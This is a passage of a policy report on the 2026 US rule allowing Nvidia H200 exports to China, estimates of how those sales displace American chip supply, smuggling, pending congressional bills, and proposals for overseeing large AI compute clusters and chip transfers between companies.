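The rule limits a chip's memory bandwidth and requires its total processing performance to be below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8) and qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's B200 scores 36,000 (4,500 × 8) and does not.

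Only exports from the United States get the easier review, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The importer pays a 25% tariff on the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A seller may send China no more than half the volume of a product that it has shipped for use in the United States since launch. IFP assumes that Nvidia had sold roughly 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025 and that 75% of them went to the United States. The limit is then

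2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 790,000 chips.

IFP puts the combined ceiling for Nvidia and AMD at up to one million chips, because the real sales figures may be higher. The cap barely reflects current scarcity, since it depends on past American purchases. H200 purchases in 2024 allow exports in 2026, no matter how long American customers are waiting for chips by then.

The exporter's certificate deals with scarcity more directly. The exporter must show that filling a Chinese order won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that the Chinese chips won't take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, the rule could count even a late gaming card as a delay. But it allows for "normal lead times", and a two-week delay caused by an export is hard to detect when customers already wait a year.

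BIS did not explain how an exporter should prove any of this. Nvidia can describe its own orders, but it can't know what TSMC would do with a wafer Nvidia gave up. IFP suggests that officials ask TSMC and the memory makers directly. Officials may have had little time for this. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

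### When does a Chinese order displace an American one?

IFP proposed its own test in March 2026. Under that test, new production for China takes capacity from American customers if the Chinese and American chips share at least one input that is scarce and would otherwise have gone into chips for American use.

Two chips may need exactly the same part, such as a memory stack, so that each stack used in one is unavailable for the other. Or they may need different parts made on the same machines, in which case making fewer of one chip allows more of the other only if the supplier changes which parts it makes.

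| Input | What the H200 uses | Chips that need the same part | Chips that need the same factory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC's 4-nanometre process | None of its main rivals | Blackwell, Rubin, TPU v7, Trainium3 |
| HBM | Stacks of eight HBM3e dies | B200, MI325X, TPU v7 | Trainium3, Rubin |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | TPU v7, AMD's MI355X | Blackwell, Rubin |

Nvidia can quickly shift supply between H200s and B200s because it can put the memory stacks it has bought into either chip. Shifting factory capacity takes longer because memory makers negotiate orders six to twelve months ahead. A short run of H200s therefore mostly threatens B200 supply, while years of steady production could also delay Rubin. TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90% of their tools, and it has been converting older lines to newer generations. If Nvidia keeps ordering H200s, TSMC has reason to convert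 fewer older lines.

All three inputs were short in 2026, so the least certain condition is that the capacity would otherwise have served Americans. Nvidia provided some evidence for this in March, when it stopped making H200s and moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, which had confirmed orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies. It had made about 250,000 H200s since early January, but Beijing had not approved their import. CNAS quoted a person familiar with the decision as saying Nvidia had to choose what was certain, "especially when there's a shortage of supply for its advanced stuff."

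Customers often reserve capacity at TSMC long before they decide which product to make with it, which is why Nvidia could change its mind so late. The decision shows that Nvidia had American buyers for the capacity, but not how many Rubins it gained, since the two chips use different generations of logic and memory. A few weeks later, Huang announced that H200 production would restart because China had approved some purchases.

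Which buyers lose supply depends on how Nvidia gets the capacity to make chips for China. If it uses capacity it has already reserved, buyers of Blackwell and Rubin wait longer, and a developer like xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia, is more exposed than one with several suppliers. If Nvidia books extra capacity, less may be left for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or even Apple's phones. Industry sources told IFP that Amkor was packaging most H200s for China, so these chips probably strained TSMC's own packaging lines less than they strained the memory supply.

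### What one H200 costs in computing power

An H200 has six stacks of HBM and a B200 has eight of the same kind. If the supply of stacks is fixed, each H200 uses up the memory for three-quarters of a B200, and 100,000 H200s displace about 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast (4,500 ÷ 1,979), so the loss for each H200 is

6/8 × 4,500/1,979 ≈ 1.7 times its own computing power.

By this estimate, the United States loses more than China gains. The calculation assumes that memory makers can't produce any extra stacks and that every stack saved would go into a B200 for American use. IFP describes the result as a maximum. If only a share *s* of the memory would have gone into such B200s, the loss is 1.7 × *s*.

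| Share of memory that would have gone into American B200s | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Loss per H200, as a multiple of its own power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 56,000 | 1.3 |
| 59% | 44,000 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 19,000 | 0.4 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second row would apply if the extra B200s were distributed around the world in the usual proportions, since about 75% of AI computing power is in the United States. The share could be much lower if Chinese orders led memory makers to switch more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Buyers of phones and PCs would then bear part of the shortage, and American AI companies would lose fewer chips. If the share is below 59%, China gains more computing power than the United States loses.

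The result also depends on which input is scarcest. An H200 has one large logic die and a B200 has two, so if logic were the limit, an H200 would displace only half a B200 and the loss would be about 1.1. For work that depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, as much inference does, a B200 is only about 1.7 times as fast as an H200, so the loss would be around 1.25 if the memory supply were fixed.

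IFP's figures for some other chips look too high. It estimates a loss of nearly two if the memory would otherwise have gone into Amazon's Trainium3, but it counts stacks rather than dies. Trainium3 stacks have twelve dies instead of the H200's eight, so the dies from six H200 stacks make only four Trainium3 stacks. The loss is about 1.3 when counted in dies.

The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made by early March could have displaced at most about 190,000 B200s. Nvidia's customers had 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025, so the loss was at most about 5% of that backlog. A loss of that size would still matter to a developer waiting for its share, but it is a small part of the shortage.

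### The chips that Nvidia already had

IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing H200s would harm American customers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Recorded combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell.

Yet H200s already running in data centres were in great demand. The median price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. At $4.00, a chip that cost $27,000, the price reportedly offered to Chinese customers, would earn back its purchase price in

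27,000 ÷ 4 = 6,750 hours, or about nine months,

before the cost of the server, building and electricity. That looks like a good investment, so it is surprising that Americans bought so few. A likely reason is that a company with limited electricity would rather give it to Blackwells, which do more work per watt. The H200s would then be surplus even though computing power was scarce.

Price may be another reason. Online prices for an H200 in the United States were around $30,000 to $34,000, though some large customers could reportedly get one for $17,000 to $19,000. IFP says that a sale to China diverts a chip if even one American customer would have bought it at the Chinese price. By that standard, if a single university wanted ten H200s at $27,000, selling those ten to China would be a diversion, but that would hardly be a reason to stop the sale of the other 699,990.

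### The case for selling anyway

In January, Huang described the extra production for China as an expansion, with Nvidia's supply chain "fired up" and H200s "flowing through the line". If suppliers had spare capacity, making chips for China did not have to reduce supply to anyone else. But in March he forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin through 2027 and said "we are going to be short". Nvidia seems unlikely to have spare capacity for the older H200 while it is short of its best chips, unless the two need different inputs.

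Chinese orders could increase American supply in the long run, though not in 2026, if they led memory makers to build more factories. But suppliers would have to believe the orders would last, and both governments have given them reason to doubt it.

Supporters also argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and money spent on Nvidia doesn't go to Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. Huang told Patel in April that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this argument, the sales are worthwhile even if Americans lose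 some chips.

Critics doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips. On the day BIS published the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200. Chinese officials later told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. That way, China could use American chips where its own were weakest and still reserve a large market for its own industry.

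The chips would also help China immediately. IFP estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. CNAS says the chips would help the Chinese military even if it never used an H200, because they would free older chips for other users. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that with free access to Nvidia's chips, China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

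Events since then have given both sides some evidence. Beijing kept most H200s out, which supports the critics. But Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, for over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These cards may also affect American supply. If they resemble Nvidia's earlier RTX Pro cards, they use no HBM but do need logic wafers.

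### How many chips has China received?

Far fewer H200s have reached mainland China than the United States approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) summarises the details of licence applications that Mast published in November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says the approvals took six months.

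Chinese import licences were the main obstacle to H200 deliveries. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. The first H200s had arrived under Chinese licences by late August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
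|---|---|---|
| Sales that companies asked to make | 3.4 million, including AMD's | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Sales that BIS approved | More than 879,000, including AMD's | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| H200 imports that Beijing was likely to approve, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| H200s that reached several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 each | AsiaOne |

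Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia may not yet have counted most of it as sold. The figure for the size of that stock comes from two unnamed people and could also be too high.

If the estimate is roughly right, the unused stock has about a third of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. American customers may have received fewer B200s because Nvidia made these chips, which so far haven't benefited China either. Nvidia could in principle offer them to buyers elsewhere, though they lose value the longer they go unsold.

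On 17 November, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. She said orders for newer chips such as Vera Rubin would protect Nvidia's total revenue, according to Technopolis News. This supports IFP's argument, because a company that can replace its Chinese sales so easily must have other customers waiting.

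The day before, the US government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. At the last quarter's rate, licensed Hopper sales would have been less than $10 billion a year. Chips in Malaysia or Singapore may therefore matter much more to American supply than H200s in China. American companies will benefit only if they have the power and buildings to use the chips Nvidia can no longer sell to those data centres.

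### Smuggling and location checks

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that smugglers bring into China. In November, three people told Reuters, without giving a number, that small quantities of H200s had entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Mast's committee alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its licensed sales.

Prices suggest that smuggling is very profitable. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Eight H200s alone cost $216,000 at the licensed price, and the rest of the server explains only part of the difference. The high price also suggests that smugglers can't bring in nearly enough servers to meet demand.

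Technopolis News reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which American companies are not allowed to sell to China. These signs are weaker evidence of smuggling than they might seem, because the developers may have rented the systems in other countries.

Each smuggled Blackwell leaves one fewer for lawful buyers, so the Chinese user gains as much computing power as another buyer loses. IFP's ratio of 1.7 doesn't apply, because it compares an old chip with the better chip that could have been made with the same memory. But a smuggled B200 gives China more than twice the computing power of an H200, and the seller isn't held to a cap and doesn't file a certificate.

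CNAS recommends location verification to make smuggling harder. In one version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the chip seem closer than it is. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the message has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a chip can't be in mainland China.

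The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key. A chip that stops responding could be in China or switched off. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check.

### What Congress wants to change

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers legal priority over Chinese ones. It would also have barred companies from offering Chinese buyers discounts that they refused to American ones. The bill failed in late 2025, but the certificate that BIS introduced a few weeks later includes similar ideas.

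Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), it would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons, requiring the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Roll Call (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite White House opposition. According to MeriTalk, Mast has said he wants American and allied companies to get the best technology first, without having to compete with Chinese buyers.

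The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Its supporters on the House Foreign Affairs Committee want better security practices for exported chips and new technology to protect them.

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It contains both acts and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote, but Bloomberg expected the new controls to pass within days. Mast published the H200 applications only after BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips. Under his bill, lawmakers would learn of such sales in time to object.

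## Should anyone outside the companies oversee where accelerators go?

The defence bill before Congress would give lawmakers notice of advanced chip sales to China. When such chips move between two American companies, officials may learn of it only from the press or a securities filing. People who want more oversight usually argue that governments can learn a lot about AI by tracking chips.

### The case for regulating through compute

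*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the argument. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds, but a chip can only be in one place at a time.

Sastry and colleagues point to four properties of compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, since a supplier can refuse to sell them, and quantifiable, since officials can count them and calculate how many operations they perform. So few companies make chips that rules for a handful of firms can cover almost the whole supply.

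Sastry and colleagues argue that chips make part of AI countable. Governments could use them to see who can train advanced models, steer compute towards particular uses, or enforce a ban. The 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had argued in 2023 that one reason nuclear arms control worked was that inspectors could count the weapons, and that AI is different because its essence is "conceptual".

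Early critics such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard warned that requiring a licence to use large amounts of compute, one form of outside oversight, could keep out competitors and concentrate power. The shortage strengthens this objection, because a newcomer that has already waited a year for chips might then have to wait for a licence.

Others doubt that compute is a good measure of danger. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds may miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Later evidence partly supports this warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training, such as from letting it use more compute to answer a question. But it also found that more compute in initial training still makes models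 better, so a very large training run remains a useful warning sign.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 could be matched in 2028 with 0.5 × 10^26, which is below a threshold of 10^26. Meanwhile, more models cross the threshold as budgets grow. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

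### What changes when chips move within a country

When a carmaker hands its data centre to an AI developer, the chips and the building stay the same, so satellite images show nothing new. Export rules don't apply because nothing has left the country. But the chips' new user could have an excellent safety team or none at all, and will use them for a different purpose. Chips that may have trained software that can only drive a car may now train a general model that can also write malware.

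The small number of chip makers helps less with tracking diversion between companies than with controlling exports. Nvidia knew about the Tesla swap because it was shipping the chips. If Tesla had installed them and then let X use them over a network, Nvidia might never have found out. A register that listed only chips, owners and addresses would not show such a change either.

### Three laws that look at the developer

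The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, the company that puts the model on the European market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

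California's threshold is ten times higher. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or starts a training run intended to exceed that amount. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, so the law covers only some of the newer sources of improvement.

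A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will also have to file a statement naming their main owners.

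| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the duties | The model's provider | The developer | The developer |
| Duties of a chip owner that develops no such model | None | None | None |
| Affiliates | No revenue test | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million |
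| Must anyone report a transfer of chips? | No | No | No, though a transfer of the model requires a new statement |

The two state laws define affiliates as companies where one controls the other or the same party controls both, but they don't define control. An affiliate's revenue can qualify a developer as large, but the affiliate itself has no duties as a result.

### The federal duty that disappeared

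The United States briefly had a policy for tracking large clusters of AI chips. President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast connections between the chips. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct.

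In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company that no longer met the conditions would keep filing until it had filed seven reports with no changes. Both sides of a transfer would therefore have left a record. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the same threshold for computing power as the proposal, but a higher one for network speed.

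The threshold was too high for the Tesla swap. At 16-bit precision, a cluster would need

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so about 50,500 would be enough to reach the threshold. The 12,000 chips that went to X would have reached at most a quarter of it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A new order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under the old one. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* describes the confusion this caused. The order that the BIS proposal was meant to carry out was gone, but the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. A later president could use the same power without a new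 AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

### What if a carmaker hands over its cluster?

Suppose that a carmaker has 120,000 H100s in one data centre, ten times as many as in the Tesla swap. It hands them to a small, privately held AI developer with the same controlling owner. The next day, the developer starts training its first general-purpose model, which it plans to sell in Europe and the United States. At 40% use, the chips perform

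120,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

The model passes the European threshold on day 3 and the American ones on day 25. The table assumes that the New York law is in force and that the developer chooses the size of the training run on day 1.

| When | What happens | New duties under the three laws |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer takes over the cluster | None |
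| Day 1 | It starts a run planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP | Publish a risk plan, begin regular risk summaries and file New York's ownership statement |
| By day 15 | Two weeks have passed since it planned the run | Notify the European Commission |
| Release | Customers get the model | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| After a critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | Report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

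All these duties belong to the developer. The carmaker had none before the handover either, because driving software probably isn't adaptable enough to count as a general-purpose model. If the developer had already trained a frontier model, the handover would only let it train the next one sooner.

The carmaker's revenue matters, however. Suppose it earns $90 billion a year and the developer only $20 million. If they are affiliates, the developer counts as large and has to publish the risk plan. If the owner does not control the carmaker, the developer can skip the plan, the regular summaries and New York's statement, but it still has to publish a shorter report about the model and disclose incidents. It can take years to settle whether somebody controls a company, as the dispute over Musk's control of Tesla shows.

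New York's disclosure rules could also reveal the payment. If the carmaker received 6% of the developer's shares in exchange for the cluster, the developer would have to name the carmaker as an owner in its statement, but wouldn't have to mention the cluster.

An honest developer would therefore tell officials about its training run, but not where the chips came from. Officials might not notice a developer that kept quiet about its run. California's annual review must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A list of clusters would help with this, because officials could see which users of large clusters had not declared themselves and ask them why.

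### A register of large clusters

Operators of large clusters already know how many chips they have, so filing the reports would take little work. Timing is a harder problem, because a developer with 120,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in less than four weeks, and a quarterly report might arrive after the training run had finished. The 2024 proposal dealt with this by covering planned activity as well as past activity.

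Epoch AI already publishes the owners and some of the users of large data centres, so a register that listed only owners would add little. Officials would learn more from each main user's share of a cluster and any planned change of user. This information would also be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that staff who leave the regulator for a company could take sensitive knowledge with them.

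A more ambitious option is a global register to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. Each chip would carry a physical identifier. Smugglers would find it hard to make unregistered chips, because modern chip factories are so difficult to build. But governments would have to agree on the rules and trust one another's reports, and corrupt officials might misuse the data.

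The best objection to either register is that some dangerous models need very little compute. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of only 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A hundred H100s could reach it in about a month. A register of large clusters would not include so few chips, and a register broad enough to include them would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses and laboratories. A register is therefore useful only for the risks of the largest general models. For those models, a threshold near the old federal one for clusters would keep the number of filings small, though a company could stay below it by spreading its chips over several sites.

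### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments could require the same of cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The 2023 US executive order on AI moved toward requiring such checks, but only for foreign customers. The checks could identify users whom a register of chip owners would miss, and officials would know whom to contact after an incident.

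Cloud companies already have much of the information an overseer would need because they bill by the chip-hour. Sastry and colleagues point out that these companies can sometimes tell what a customer is doing without reading its data. A cluster that runs a model for users has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

These checks would be least reliable in the carmaker's case, because the carmaker would be checking a developer with the same controlling owner. If that owner wanted to hide the arrangement, the carmaker's staff would have little reason to report it. If the carmaker gave up the data centre, there might be no cloud provider to do the check.

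Anthropic rents computing power from its rivals Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and closer monitoring could teach them more about its training runs. A rule could reduce this risk by limiting the checks to the customer's identity and total compute, which the cloud company already knows. A customer could also spread its work over several clouds to stay below a reporting limit. Splitting the work is easy for small experiments but slows down a large training run, as SpaceX found when it tried to link its distant Colossus sites.

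### Reporting transfers between affiliates

A rule could require a company to tell a regulator when it lets an affiliate use, say, 10,000 H100s for more than a month. Such a rule would have covered the Tesla swap in December 2023 if it included delivery slots and defined affiliates broadly. The report could have been a single page listing the number of chips, the new user, the dates and anything received in return.

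A rule that covers only transfers between affiliates would miss much larger ones. SpaceX let Anthropic, which is not an affiliate, use more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. If officials worry about what a new user might train, they should care about that transfer at least as much as about one between Musk's own companies. A safety rule should therefore cover every large change of user, while a rule for affiliates alone makes more sense as protection for shareholders.

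The effect on business depends on whether companies must report a transfer or get permission for it. At the roughly $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic was paying in June, holding up 220,000 GPUs for a 30-day review would cost

220,000 × 720 hours × $5.27 ≈ $830 million in rent.

Filing a report within a few days of the transfer would be almost no burden by comparison. The report would come too late to stop a bad transfer, but months sooner than the public learned of the Tesla swap.

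New York may be able to start this oversight without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask large developers to report when they gain control of a big cluster. It would have more trouble getting reports from a carmaker that has no duties under the act.

### Government priority orders

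The Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to fill orders needed for national defence before other orders. If the government used this power for accelerators, Nvidia would have to move the government's order to the front of its queue. The act protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delay to comply.

Putting a government's chip order ahead of others could help in an emergency, for instance if the government needed compute to defend hospitals against a wave of cyberattacks. A small order would barely affect other buyers. Nvidia's customers had 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025, so 12,000 chips would have been about 0.3% of the queue. An order for 500,000 would have been 14%, and some developers would have had finished data centres without chips to put in them.

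A priority order redirects chips to the government, or to a company the government favours, but doesn't create any more of them. The US president can tell an American designer whom to serve first, but has no such power over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

The main reason for caution is the danger of favouritism. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, critical infrastructure and space, so many AI companies could argue that their work qualifies. A politically connected developer might then get chips before a competitor that ordered earlier. The government can avoid this problem by renting compute like any other customer, unless it needs more than it can rent in time.

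### Are markets and boards enough?

Opponents of all four proposals can point to the Colossus rental, which moved chips to a company that needed them more without any official deciding who should get them. Suppliers have good reason to check whether customers are ready, and boards can protect shareholders from unfair deals. CNAS, which wants the government to make sure every chip goes to its most valuable use, also expects market forces to end the shortage, though only after years.

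Markets tend to allocate chips to the user who will pay most, who may not be the most careful. If a model trained on rented chips harms other people, neither the owner nor the renter bears all of the losses. Boards don't solve this because their main duty is to the company. Tesla's directors, for example, could have negotiated an excellent price for the 12,000 H100s without asking what X or xAI would do with them.

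Even so, it doesn't follow that governments should decide where chips go. The harm would come from a model, and the three laws already regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. But officials lack a way to find developers that have not come forward. A confidential register of the largest clusters and their main users would help, without requiring anyone to ask permission before moving a chip.
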